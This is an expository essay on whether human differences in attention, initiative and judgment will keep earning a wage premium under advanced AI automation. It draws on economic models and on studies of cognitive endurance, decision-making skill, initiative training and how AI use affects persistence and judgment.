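# Whether human differences in attention and agency keep economic value under advanced automation

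## The question and the terms it needs

People differ in how long they can concentrate, how readily they start things without instruction and how well they choose what to do, and these differences have long affected what they earn. Economists, AI developers and writers on technology disagree about whether this will continue once machines do most mental work. Some expect such traits to determine who prospers, while others expect AI to supply initiative as cheaply as it already supplies computer code.

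The best-known statement of the first view is a 2025 remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that agency is "significantly more powerful and significantly more scarce" than intelligence. Karpathy added that he had got this wrong for decades because the culture around him revered IQ, as Osmani reports in *High Agency Matters* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a more economic argument in *Import AI 397* (January 2025). He wrote that AI systems had become so easy to instruct that curiosity and agency, rather than technical skill in using them, would now set people apart. He feared "inequality on steroids", with a small group getting a vast amount done while everyone else looked on. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that agency, willfulness and determination would probably be extremely valuable.

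By early 2026 this was a common idea in Silicon Valley. In the Wired article *Are You 'Agentic' Enough for the AI Era?*, Zeff (2026) quotes Akshay Kothari, a co-founder of the software company Notion, who can imagine AI becoming good even at taste and says, "Eventually, the only thing left for humans is agency." Zeff also cites an essay in Harper's whose author followed some young people in San Francisco and found that being "agentic" had less to do with productivity than with chasing attention online. Nitsuh Abebe of the New York Times, whose article is excerpted in the notebook *Agents and Agency* (2026), pointed out an obvious reason for the fashion, which was that the industry was adding agency to AI.

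If companies can build initiative and sell it, human initiative may not stay scarce. In an older essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that AI that acts on its own will be more capable and worth more money than AI that waits for a person to approve each step, so developers have a motive to remove the person. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, adds that systems learn by acting, which makes agency part of how they become more intelligent. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, says in One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* (August 2026) that human willingness to experiment seems increasingly important for getting value out of AI, but also that people no longer always have to decide what work the AI does. Carrigan (2026), in *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*, goes further and sees less room for human agency with each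 generation of models. His evidence is Mollick's own account of commissioning a map, during which the AI settled hundreds of small choices that Mollick neither saw nor understood. Mollick lost control over how the work proceeded, though he still decided that there should be a map.

As of December 2026, an AI agent can often complete a programming job that would take a skilled person a full working day, and agents can divide larger jobs among themselves. They make most of the intermediate choices without asking, but people usually still choose the overall goal.

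### Attention, agency and judgment

Attention is the limited capacity to keep one's mind on a chosen object. It is self-directed when no boss or device chooses that object. In a 1971 essay excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Herbert Simon argued that information consumes the attention of whoever receives it, so most of the burden falls on the reader. Abundant information therefore makes attention scarce, just as abundant rabbits make lettuce scarce by eating it.

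Simon also argued that a new computer reduces the demand on an organisation's attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. Suppose an AI agent drafts fifty reports a day and a manager needs six minutes to check each one. The agent has given her five hours of reading. If the agent instead read fifty incoming reports and passed on two, she would have twelve minutes of reading. Because AI can either increase or reduce the demand for attention, we cannot tell from Simon's argument alone how it affects the value of concentration.

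Scarcity also does not guarantee that the person whose attention is scarce gets the money it earns. Much of the economic research that George Loewenstein and Zachary Wojtowicz reviewed in 2025 concerns consumers, whose attention search engines and social media attract and then sell, as Conversable Economist notes in a later post. Inside a firm, control systems and incentives do much to direct workers' attention, as Jonaityte and Warglien describe in *Attention and Organizations*. The trait most directly related to pay is cognitive endurance, how well a person's performance holds up over a long stretch of mental work. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz report that it predicts wages even among people who are equally able when fresh.

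Agency, or initiative, is the disposition to set goals and to start and finish work without instruction. Osmani contrasts a brilliant engineer who waits for detailed direction and complains about unclear specifications with one who sees a problem and fixes it unasked. Writers on AI also use the word in other senses, which causes some of the disagreement. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* counts a system as an agent to the extent that it can pursue a goal robustly through unexpected circumstances, a standard that a system could meet perfectly without ever choosing a goal of its own. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, applies Simon's reasoning to AI and treats agency as something about to become abundant. He mostly means the power to get things done, since anyone who can describe a piece of software can have an AI build it, so his claim conflicts with Karpathy's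 less than it seems to. He names motivation and will as the remaining obstacles, along with the physical world, and he and Karpathy agree on that point.

Judgment also comes in two kinds. Opportunity judgment is noticing that something is worth starting or improving, and payoff judgment is knowing which action is best once the situation is known. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out a task that someone has already specified. A bakery assistant uses opportunity judgment when she notices that customers keep asking for gluten-free bread, payoff judgment when she works out that buying it in will earn more than baking it, and implementation skill when she negotiates the order with a supplier. Agency leads her to do all this when the owner has not asked. Kothari predicts that people will be left with only agency, while Altman expects "correctly deciding what to do" to matter as well.

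### How a trait gets a price

In standard economics, an input earns roughly its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of it adds while everything else stays the same. If four analysts produce 20 reports a week and five produce 23, the fifth analyst's marginal product is 3 reports. If a report sells for $400, no employer gains by paying a fifth analyst more than $1,200 a week, and competition between employers pushes the wage towards that figure. The wage depends on this marginal product, not on the average of 4.6 reports per analyst. Work can therefore be essential as a whole and still pay badly if one more worker adds little.

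An input is a complement to AI if better AI raises its value, and a substitute if better AI lowers it. Suppose Ana spots three worthwhile projects a month and Ben spots one, and AI then carries out each project for a profit of $1,000. Ana's two extra projects are worth $2,000 a month. If AI improves at execution so that each project yields $5,000, her advantage grows to $10,000, and opportunity judgment is a complement. Now suppose AI learns to find equally good projects, as many as the firm can use, for $100 each. The firm will pay a person no more than $100 per find, so Ana's advantage shrinks to $200. Opportunity judgment is now a substitute, even though Ana's is as good as before. Clark describes AI that carries out projects, while Gwern expects developers to build AI that can find them.

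Scarcity rent is pay above the amount needed to bring an input into use, which its owner earns because the supply cannot expand. For example, only ten people in a city might be able to keep a twelve-hour safety watch without lapses. Each could earn $30 an hour elsewhere and wants $10 more for the boredom, so $40 is enough to bring them in. If employers competing for the ten bid the wage up to $200, the rent is $160. The $10 for boredom is compensation, which Loewenstein and Wojtowicz also discuss, and employers would have to pay it even if thousands of people could do the job. If an AI monitor of equal quality then costs $50 an hour, the wage falls to $50 and the rent to $10. If it costs $20, the ten lose the rent and go back to their $30 jobs.

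Many of the economic studies of AI use a task model, in which production consists of tasks and each task goes to whoever does it more cheaply. A market report might require three:

| Task | Person's hours | Cost at $40 an hour | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 1 | $40 | $100 |
| Gathering data | 5 | $200 | $5 |
| Drafting | 4 | $160 | $10 |

The firm has the person choose the question and AI do the rest, which costs $55 in total, compared with $115 for AI alone and $400 for a person alone. If *w* is the hourly wage, *h* the hours a person needs for a task and *c* the cost of having AI do it equally well, the person gets the task when *w* × *h* is less than *c*. The wage must therefore be below *c* / *h*, which is $100 an hour for choosing the question and $1 an hour for gathering data.

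If the AI's cost of choosing a question falls from $100 to $20, someone who needs an hour to choose one can charge at most $20 an hour, while someone who chooses equally well in half an hour can charge up to $40. If the cost falls again to $2, those limits become $2 and $4 an hour. The quicker person can still charge twice as much as the slower one, but neither can live on the pay. Both would leave for other work if any paid better.

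### Three questions about pay

The example shows why a forecast that some trait "will be valuable" is ambiguous. The forecast could be about whether human wages stay above zero, and in practice high enough to live on. It could also be about whether wage gaps between people persist, or about what happens to the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital such as land, machines and data centres.

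The answers can differ completely. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, fifty have high initiative and earn $80,000 a year each, and the other fifty earn $50,000 each. Wages total $6.5 million, of which $1.5 million is the premium for initiative. AI then multiplies total income, but every wage stays the same and all the growth goes to owners of capital.

| Total income | Gap between two workers | Labour share | Initiative premium as a share of all income |
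|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $30,000 | 65% | 15% |
| $100 million | $30,000 | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| $1 billion | $30,000 | 0.65% | 0.15% |

The premium that workers earn for initiative stays intact in every row, but by the last row it is a negligible share of the economy's output. If the prices of meals and shirts are stable, the premium buys as many of them as before. It buys much less of anything in fixed supply whose price rises with total income, such as a house in the best location. Arguments about a "permanent underclass" of people without capital start from this loss of purchasing power.

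The level of wages and the gap between them can also change in other combinations. If AI raised all 100 wages to $500,000, wages would be high and the gap would disappear. If the two wages fell to $60,000 and $10,000, everyone would be poorer and the gap would be wider. It also matters whether one measures the gap in dollars or as a ratio. In the market-report example, the dollar gap fell from $20 an hour to $2, while the ratio stayed at two to one.

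Clark's warning about a small caste of winners is mainly about the gap rather than the labour share. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen discusses both the level of employment and the gap. He is fairly calm about employment, and expects many jobs to go on requiring humans because of comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by specialising in the work where it gives up least, even when one party is better at everything. On the gap, he reports that the extra pay he can get by working harder is "now really quite extreme". Both statements could be true while the labour share fell towards zero. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the work left for people will pay a living wage.

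### What the evidence can establish

Economic models show what follows from their assumptions. The story of Ana and Ben is a very small model, and its result depends on whether AI can find projects or only carry them out. A larger model can show how that assumption affects wages, investment and growth. This is useful because the effects are often surprising, but the model can't show whether the assumption is true.

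Measurements of personal traits come from labour markets, mostly from before AI agents existed. They can show that people with more endurance or initiative earned more, and the better studies rule out some rival explanations, such as raw ability. But employers who wanted more endurance in those years could only hire other people, who also got tired. The wage premium for these traits therefore reflects the cost of replacing one human with another, which AI changes.

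Experiments that randomly give AI to some people and not others are the best way to measure its effects, because random assignment makes the two groups alike. But the experimenter normally assigns the task, so participants have little chance to show initiative. Most experiments also last only hours or weeks and measure speed or quality, which may not translate into pay.

Workplace and payroll records show what people do outside experiments. Osmani observes that some professionals get remarkable results from the same AI tools that their colleagues barely touch, and he credits initiative. He may be right, but people who take up a new tool early may also have more skill, more freedom in their jobs or a more helpful manager, and usage records cannot easily separate these factors from initiative. Records also go out of date quickly, because they reflect the models people had at the time.

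Tests of AI's own initiative and judgment help assess what the economic models must assume. But they measure only what a system can do, and wages also depend on what it costs. An AI that found excellent projects for $100 each would affect Ana's income, but not if it cost $10,000 to find each one. There are no data on rank in a very rich automated economy, because no such economy exists. Arguments can still show which goods would stay scarce there and whether a small difference in earnings would let anyone buy them.

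## What attention and initiative earned before AI agents, and how they are gained or lost

Before AI agents, employers paid more to people who could sustain mental effort or make good decisions, and differences in intelligence explain only part of that extra pay. Initiative is harder to observe in employees, because their bosses decide much of what they do, so the clearest evidence comes from people who run their own small businesses. Training can strengthen both mental endurance and initiative. Using AI can weaken persistence and judgment, but the effect seems to depend largely on whether people ask it for help or for finished answers.

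### Endurance and wages

A student who answers half the questions correctly on a long exam may have moderate ability and stay focused throughout, or have more ability and tire quickly. Reyes (2024), in *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, found a way to tell such students apart, using the records of about 15 million high-school students who took Brazil's national college entrance exam between 2009 and 2016. The exam has 180 multiple-choice questions and an essay, and takes ten hours over two days, with no scheduled breaks. To prevent cheating, the organisers randomly give each student one of four booklets, which contain the same questions in different orders.

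This shuffling let Reyes compare how students did on the same question early and late in the day. For example, 40.8% of students correctly answered one science question when it was number 46 in their booklet, but only 29.9% did when it was number 87. Across all questions, tiredness lowered the share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points over a day, which is a lot on an exam where the average student got 34% right.

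Reyes then fitted a line to each student's answers, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions:

chance of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × position of the question

Here *a* is the student's ability when fresh, and *b*, which is usually negative, is endurance, the change in performance with each further question. Suppose one student's chance of a correct answer falls steadily from 60% to 40% during the day, while another's stays at 50%. Both average 50%, but the first student has more ability and less endurance than the second.

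Employment records showed what students from the first two cohorts earned six to nine years later. Among students with similar backgrounds and the same ability when fresh, one standard deviation more endurance was associated with 5.4% higher wages. (Moving up one standard deviation from the middle of a group typically means overtaking about a third of it.) One standard deviation more ability was associated with 15.4% higher wages. Reyes's figure for endurance is probably too low, because he measured endurance by fitting a line through each student's answers, and the errors in this rough measure hide part of the relationship. When he corrected for them, the return to endurance rose from about a third to about 70% of the return to ability.

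The return was especially high in jobs where a lapse of attention can do serious damage, such as aviation and the operation of chemical plants. Reyes also cites studies in which, as the working day went on, nurses washed their hands less often, doctors made more diagnostic mistakes and financial analysts made worse forecasts. Employers were therefore plausibly paying for better work late in the day.

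Some of the return may come from motivation or better preparation, which can also keep a student's performance from falling, and Reyes cannot separate these from a greater capacity for attention. Endurance may also have raised some wages by getting students into better colleges, since the exam lasts ten hours and largely determines which colleges they can enter. The exam measures how long students can attend to a task that someone else has set, which may differ from how well they direct their own attention. The employment records omit the self-employed, who probably need self-directed attention most.

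### Decisions and wages

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Decision-Making Skill Predicts Income in Two Countries*, measured a skill close to payoff judgment. They asked people to play the Assignment Game, in which a manager learns how much each fictional worker produces at each task and then gives every worker one task. A simplified version might look like this:

| | Packing | Repairs |
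|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Worker 2 | 7 | 1 |

A hurried manager gives Worker 1 her best task, packing, and leaves repairs to Worker 2, for a total output of 11. Swapping the two tasks raises output to 15, because Worker 2 is almost useless at repairs. In the real game there are three or four workers, their output varies from day to day, and each screen disappears after two or three seconds, so players must also choose what to look at. Many saved attention by assigning workers one at a time, in order, as the hurried manager does.

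In a sample of 1,008 full-time American workers, people who scored one standard deviation higher on decision-making skill earned about 8% more. Among 2,297 Danish workers, whose incomes came from government records, the difference was 6%. The Americans also took an IQ test. When Caplin and colleagues included both scores in one comparison and adjusted for education and demographics, an extra standard deviation of decision-making skill was associated with about $5,000 more a year and one of IQ with about $1,600, though the IQ difference could easily have been chance. They caution that in many of their comparisons the two might matter equally.

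The premium also depended on the job. In managerial and professional jobs that involve a lot of decision-making, it was 10% in the United States and 7% in Denmark. In jobs that involve little decision-making, higher scorers earned no more than others. We would expect this pattern if employers were paying for the decisions themselves. If the skill merely accompanied a privileged background, higher scorers would probably have earned more in both kinds of job.

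A computer could solve any round of the Assignment Game instantly, given the workers' average output. People's skill at such problems still predicted their income in the 2020s, presumably because the relevant facts at work seldom come in a table. Someone has to notice that one colleague is slow at repairs and another is bored with packing. The game gives players the problem and the data, so it does not test opportunity judgment or the initiative to reorganise a team without being asked.

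Demand for decision-makers had been growing for decades. *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job* (Deming, 2021) uses job advertisements to estimate that the share of American jobs requiring decision-making rose from 6% in 1960 to 34% in 2018. Most of the increase happened within occupations, so it does not simply reflect a growing number of managers. Deming attributes it to machines taking over predictable tasks and leaving people with the ones that require decisions.

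He also offers a theory of how people get better at making decisions. A worker predicts the result of each possible action from similar cases she has seen, and picks the action with the best prediction. In a routine job the cases are so alike that a few are enough. In a varied job, each year of experience keeps improving her predictions, so her pay should rise for longer. American earnings fit this theory. In 1960 full-time workers earned the most in their late thirties, and by 2017 they earned the most in their mid-fifties. The movement of workers into decision-intensive occupations accounts for about half of the change in the age pattern of earnings since 1980 and nearly all of it since 2000.

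### Training endurance and initiative

If endurance and initiative were fixed at birth, their supply could hardly respond to demand. Two large trials show that training can change them.

In *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2025) randomly chose some of 1,600 primary-school pupils in India to spend more of the school day in sustained thinking. Some of those chosen did maths problems and others played games with no academic content, so the researchers could separate the effect of practising concentration from that of practising maths. Both activities helped. The pupils' performance declined 22% less than other pupils' did over the course of listening exercises, academic problems and IQ tests, and their school results improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

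The gain in school results is small, but it is informative because the pupils who played the games had learned no extra maths. Brown and colleagues also found that another year of schooling improved endurance only in better schools. Poor children tire sooner on average and attend schools that offer fewer chances to think for long stretches, so part of the wage premium for endurance may be a reward for having gone to a good school. The trial did not follow the pupils into work, so we do not know whether the endurance they gained pays as well as the endurance Reyes measured.

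*Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business in West Africa* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2017) reports the best trial of initiative training, which took place in Lomé, Togo. It defines personal initiative as a "self-starting, future-oriented, and persistent proactive mindset", which is close to agency as defined above. The researchers randomly assigned 1,500 owners of very small businesses to three equal groups. One group was offered a well-known business course covering accounting, marketing, staff management and formal registration. Another was offered a course on starting things unprompted, spotting opportunities, setting goals and overcoming obstacles. The third received no training. Both courses had 36 hours of classes over four weeks, followed by monthly visits from a trainer.

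Over the following two and a half years, monthly profits in the initiative group were 30%, or about $60, higher than in the untrained group. Profits in the standard-course group were 11% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The initiative course cost $756 per person invited, so it paid for itself in about a year.

Campos and colleagues found that owners who took the initiative course introduced more new products, and these were more often their own ideas than copies of what others sold. They also invested and borrowed more. They adopted almost as many good business practices as owners who had taken the standard course, although the initiative course did not focus on teaching those practices. Apparently many owners could find out how to keep accounts or compare prices once they were in the habit of looking for improvements. Here initiative made implementation skill more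 useful and also helped people acquire it.

These owners kept what their initiative earned, whereas an employee who thinks of a new product gives most of the gain to her employer unless other firms notice and compete to hire her. Some of the extra profit probably compensated the owners or their families for longer hours rather than for better ideas, because the businesses used more labour without using more paid workers. If some of it also came from customers who had previously bought from a neighbour, training every owner in Lomé would raise profits by less than 30%.

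### What AI use does to practice

Brown and colleagues' pupils gained endurance by doing work that required it. A tool that does the hard part might therefore deprive people of that practice. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether even brief use of AI makes people give up sooner. In the first experiment, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, some with a chatbot that would supply the answer on request and some without. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Pay did not depend on the answers, and anyone could skip a problem.

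People who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. These gaps are larger than the true effect because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the three-point gap in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance.

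Most of the harm in the second experiment occurred among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people with no AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start. It is also unclear whether an effect that appears after 15 minutes grows over years of use or disappears by the next morning.

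Evidence over a longer period comes from ALEKS, an online system on which millions of American students practise maths. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph, which were much harder to hand over. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students, but did not change among ten-year-olds. On a college placement test, students also became faster at word problems when they were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised, so it is unlikely that they had simply become quicker at maths.

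They had also learned less. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students used to get a question right, about 53% would now. The estimate is imprecise, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The study measures knowledge of maths rather than endurance, but students who spend less time on hard problems also get less practice at concentrating, which Brown and colleagues found to matter.

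AI does not have to replace practice. In a school trial by Bastani and colleagues that Yao (2026) reviews, students who had an ordinary chatbot for maths practice later scored 17% lower on exams taken without AI, while students whose chatbot gave hints did not score lower. In a Sierra Leone trial reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in 48 secondary-school maths classrooms used a guided-learning version of Google's chatbot in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Among the 1,763 pupils in the trial, access raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. According to Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, this is equivalent to more than a year of typical progress, and in over 90% of conversations pupils were trying to understand the maths rather than just get an answer.

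Ghahramani (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, that the trial covered 12 schools and had the support of the country's education ministry. Google was testing its own product, so an independent replication would make the result more convincing. The trial is also not very informative about initiative, because teachers decided when pupils used the chatbot.

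### Who keeps practising

Outside a classroom, people must make themselves practise. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied this among very skilled young programmers. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests where nothing effectively prevents the use of AI, and identified those who had reached the finals of two international competitions held under supervision and without AI. Codeforces does not record who used AI, so Yao looked for its likely traces, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

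Among users who had not reached either competition, those with stronger traces of AI improved more slowly. Users whose traces were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall of 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear relationship among users who had reached the finals. Some finalists in the university competition had started programming since AI assistants appeared. Among them, those whose practice had shifted furthest towards the AI pattern were on teams that scored somewhat higher.

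Yao suggests that some people use AI instead of practising while others use it to practise better, and that qualifying rounds without AI remove the first group. His evidence is only suggestive. Good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, the change in practice does not line up neatly with the release of any AI tool, and the result for finalists falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The data also cannot show whether the finalists were more diligent to begin with or worked harder because they knew a test was coming. If the test caused the effort, schools and employers could get more effort by setting such tests.

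AI has also affected people in the same job differently in other professions. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted documents with AI and later completed a task without it. Senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had the AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them scored either poorly or well. Even experts can lose skill. Another study that Yao cites found that after clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4%.

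### Accepting an answer without checking it

AI can also affect judgment while people are using it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the solver must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right one is five. Participants could consult a chatbot, but they did not know that it gave the correct answer to some puzzles and confidently gave the tempting one to others.

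In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong advice about four times in five. Having the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by 12 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong. This worsened their calibration, the match between how good they thought they were and how good they were.

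People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to accept a wrong answer in this experiment, but not in the second one. People who trusted AI more followed its advice more often in both. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right, the share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. Workers may do less well than this, because many jobs pay for good results but give slow or unclear feedback.

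A chatbot that is wrong half the time is a harsh test, because current systems would solve such puzzles easily and people may reasonably trust a source that is nearly always right. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw himself says that the experiments do not map how people use AI in everyday life and that relying on AI can improve judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that people were less willing to admit ignorance once they had AI advice, even when they were paid for accuracy, but it used questions chosen because the AI would almost always get them wrong. Both studies are most relevant to work near the limit of what AI can do, where its mistakes are more common and someone has to catch them.

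### Why a past premium does not predict a future one

Endurance and good decisions have earned a premium, and AI seems to be making some people worse at both. Those who keep these abilities can be expected to earn even more only if AI doesn't reduce the demand for them.

A wage premium reflects both what a trait produces and how hard it is to replace, as Ana's did when AI learned to find projects. Suppose Dana and Eli check insurance claims. They are equally accurate in the morning, but in the afternoon Eli misses two errors that Dana would catch, and each costs the firm $30. Dana's endurance is worth $60 a day. But if the firm could bring in a fresh checker for the last few hours at an extra cost of $25, it would pay Dana at most $25 more than Eli. AI could change this in either direction:

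| Situation | Value of Dana's endurance per day | Cost of replacing it | Highest premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60 | $25 | $25 |
| AI rechecks every claim | $60 | $2 | $2 |
| AI settles easy claims and leaves the difficult ones, where an error costs $300 and a fresh checker needs hours to learn each case | $600 | $200 | $200 |

An economist who studied the firm before AI arrived would have found a premium of up to $25, but could not have predicted from it which of the other rows would come next. Dana is equally good at her job in every row. Reyes's 5.4% figure can't be used to predict what happens after AI arrives either.

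The wage premium for a skill can change within a generation, even without AI agents. Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, found that social skills earned a much larger premium in the United States in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills*, which uses tests that Swedish men took on entering military service, found that logical reasoning became more valuable relative to vocabulary. It estimates that this change in returns explains 37% of the rise in young men's reasoning scores, and schools and parents began to emphasize reasoning more. If endurance or initiative became very valuable, families and schools would probably try to develop more of it. The trials in India and Togo suggest they could, and the larger supply would then shrink the premium.

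If AI use wears down most people's endurance, the supply of people like Dana would fall instead. Their pay would rise in the third row of the table, where difficult claims still need an alert person. In the second row, people who had kept the habit of concentrating would not be paid much more, because the firm could get the same result for $2, but those who had lost it would be worse off whenever the AI was unavailable.

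Employers must also be able to tell who has the skill. Two of Yao's programmers can submit equally good work with AI even if only one could have done it alone. Yao cites experiments by Cowgill and colleagues in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made evaluators 4% to 9% less accurate at picking the better candidates. A firm that cannot distinguish Dana from Eli will offer both the same wage, even if Dana's endurance is worth $600 a day.

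All these returns measure gaps between workers, not the level of wages or the labour share. If every wage in Brazil fell by half, the premium for endurance would still be 5.4%.

The historical record is most encouraging for decision-making, which became more valuable as computers took over routine work. But Deming himself warned in 2021 against assuming this would continue. In his theory, experienced workers earn more because they have seen more cases and can better predict what will happen, and machine learning also makes predictions from cases. He expected machine learning to become a better substitute for people as the data improved, and thought the effects might be larger in occupations where experience had mattered most.

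## Models of one worker with an AI tool

Deming worried that machines would learn to make the decisions themselves. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), which presents the most detailed economic model of judgment and AI, instead assumes that AI helps people carry out their ideas but does not supply the ideas. Under this assumption, better AI makes it more valuable to notice what is worth doing. If AI can notice such things too, the same equations can imply that better AI makes this skill less valuable.

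### A worker who keeps finding improvements

In each round, a designer looks for a way to improve a chair. She spots one with probability *g*, which represents her opportunity judgment, and gains *M*, the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort. If she spots nothing, she stops.

Let *V* be the expected value of the whole process. With probability *g* she gains *M* and is back where she started, with the same expected value ahead of her. This gives

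*V* = *g* × (*M* + *V*), and therefore *V* = *gM* / (1 − *g*)

Small differences in *g* lead to large differences in output, because each opportunity a designer spots gives her the chance to spot another. If *M* is 1, a designer who spots an opportunity 50% of the time produces 1 on average. One who spots an opportunity 80% of the time produces 4 on average, although she is only 1.6 times as likely to succeed in each round.

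If design software raises *M* from 1 to 3, the two designers produce 3 and 12. The gap triples from 3 to 9, while the ratio stays at four to one. Opportunity judgment therefore complements any tool that raises *M* and leaves *g* unchanged. Real projects run out of good ideas, so Agrawal and colleagues also consider versions in which *g* falls each round and people care less about distant gains. Those changes make the multiplier on *M* smaller, but a tool that raises *M* still widens the gap.

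Agrawal and colleagues treat *V* as the worker's wage. This leaves out the owner of the AI, who may charge for it, and the customers, who may pay less for each improvement once every designer has the same software. We can therefore use the model to compare one worker with another, but not to draw conclusions about the labour share.

### Implementation skill and payoff judgment

The gain *M* depends on the designer's effort and on how much her implementation skill achieves with it. Agrawal and colleagues define a cognitive tool as something that makes success more likely or effort less burdensome, while reducing the benefit of extra effort relative to the burden it adds. People with such a tool put less effort into each improvement and are still better off. If a drawing would take a skilled draughtsman one hour and a clumsy one three, software that produces it saves the clumsy one three times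 as much work. The tool is therefore worth more to the clumsy draughtsman, and the skilled one's skill loses much of its value. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that the tool does the same job as the skill.

Payoff judgment is more complicated. In the main example, a doctor uses AI to help with diagnosis but must still know which treatment to give. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), a magazine article by the same economists, puts the distinction more generally, defining prediction as assigning probabilities to outcomes and judgment as assigning values to consequences. Suppose a patient's recovery is worth $1,000 and requires both a correct diagnosis and a doctor who knows the right treatment. One doctor knows it in 90% of cases and another in 50%.

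| Accuracy of diagnosis | Value with the 90% doctor | Value with the 50% doctor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, without AI | $630 | $350 | $280 |
| 90%, with AI | $810 | $450 | $360 |
| 60%, with AI and much less effort | $540 | $300 | $240 |

In the second row, AI makes payoff judgment more valuable because a good choice of treatment is useful more often. In the third row, the doctors rely on the AI so heavily that their diagnoses get worse. They might still prefer to use it, for example if it saved each of them $100 worth of time per patient, but payoff judgment would be worth less than it was without AI. AI therefore raises the value of payoff judgment only if it makes success more likely even after people reduce their effort.

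No such condition applies to opportunity judgment. Someone who spots more opportunities uses the tool more often and benefits each time from any effort it saves and any improvement in the result, whereas payoff judgment affects only what a success is worth.

Shaw and Nave's experiments with misleading chatbots showed that people don't always reduce their effort sensibly. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* reports an experiment in which, among equally able people, those who judged their own limits more accurately gained more from AI.

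Some evidence on opportunity judgment comes from a study by Teodoridis, which Agrawal and colleagues cite. It examined what happened when Microsoft's Kinect, a cheap motion-sensing camera for video games, became available to researchers. Specialists in machine vision published less, while generalists who were better at seeing uses for the camera benefited more. This is what the model predicts for a tool that replaces a technical skill. But the Kinect could not suggest research projects, so the study cannot show how a tool with that ability would affect researchers.

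### Why inequality might fall and then rise

A better tool narrows pay gaps by helping less skilled people most, but it also widens them by multiplying the gains of people who spot more opportunities. For example, suppose two designers are fast and two are slow, and in each pair one spots an opportunity for improvement 60% of the time and the other 50%. Without a tool, an improvement is worth $400 to a fast designer and $200 to a slow one. A good tool raises these figures to $500 and $400. With an excellent tool, speed no longer matters, and an improvement is worth $1,200 to all four.

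| Designer | No tool | Good tool | Excellent tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, spots 60% | $600 | $750 | $1,800 |
| Fast, spots 50% | $400 | $500 | $1,200 |
| Slow, spots 60% | $300 | $600 | $1,800 |
| Slow, spots 50% | $200 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | $400 | $350 | $600 |
| Ratio of highest to lowest | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The dollar gap falls and then rises, while the ratio falls throughout. Agrawal and colleagues, who measure inequality mainly by the variance of wages, also note that relative inequality can fall while absolute inequality rises.

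The dollar gap falls at first only if people's differences in skill are large enough relative to their differences in judging opportunities. If the two better judges spotted opportunities 80% of the time instead of 60%, the gap would grow from the start, rising from $1,400 to $1,600 and then to $3,600.

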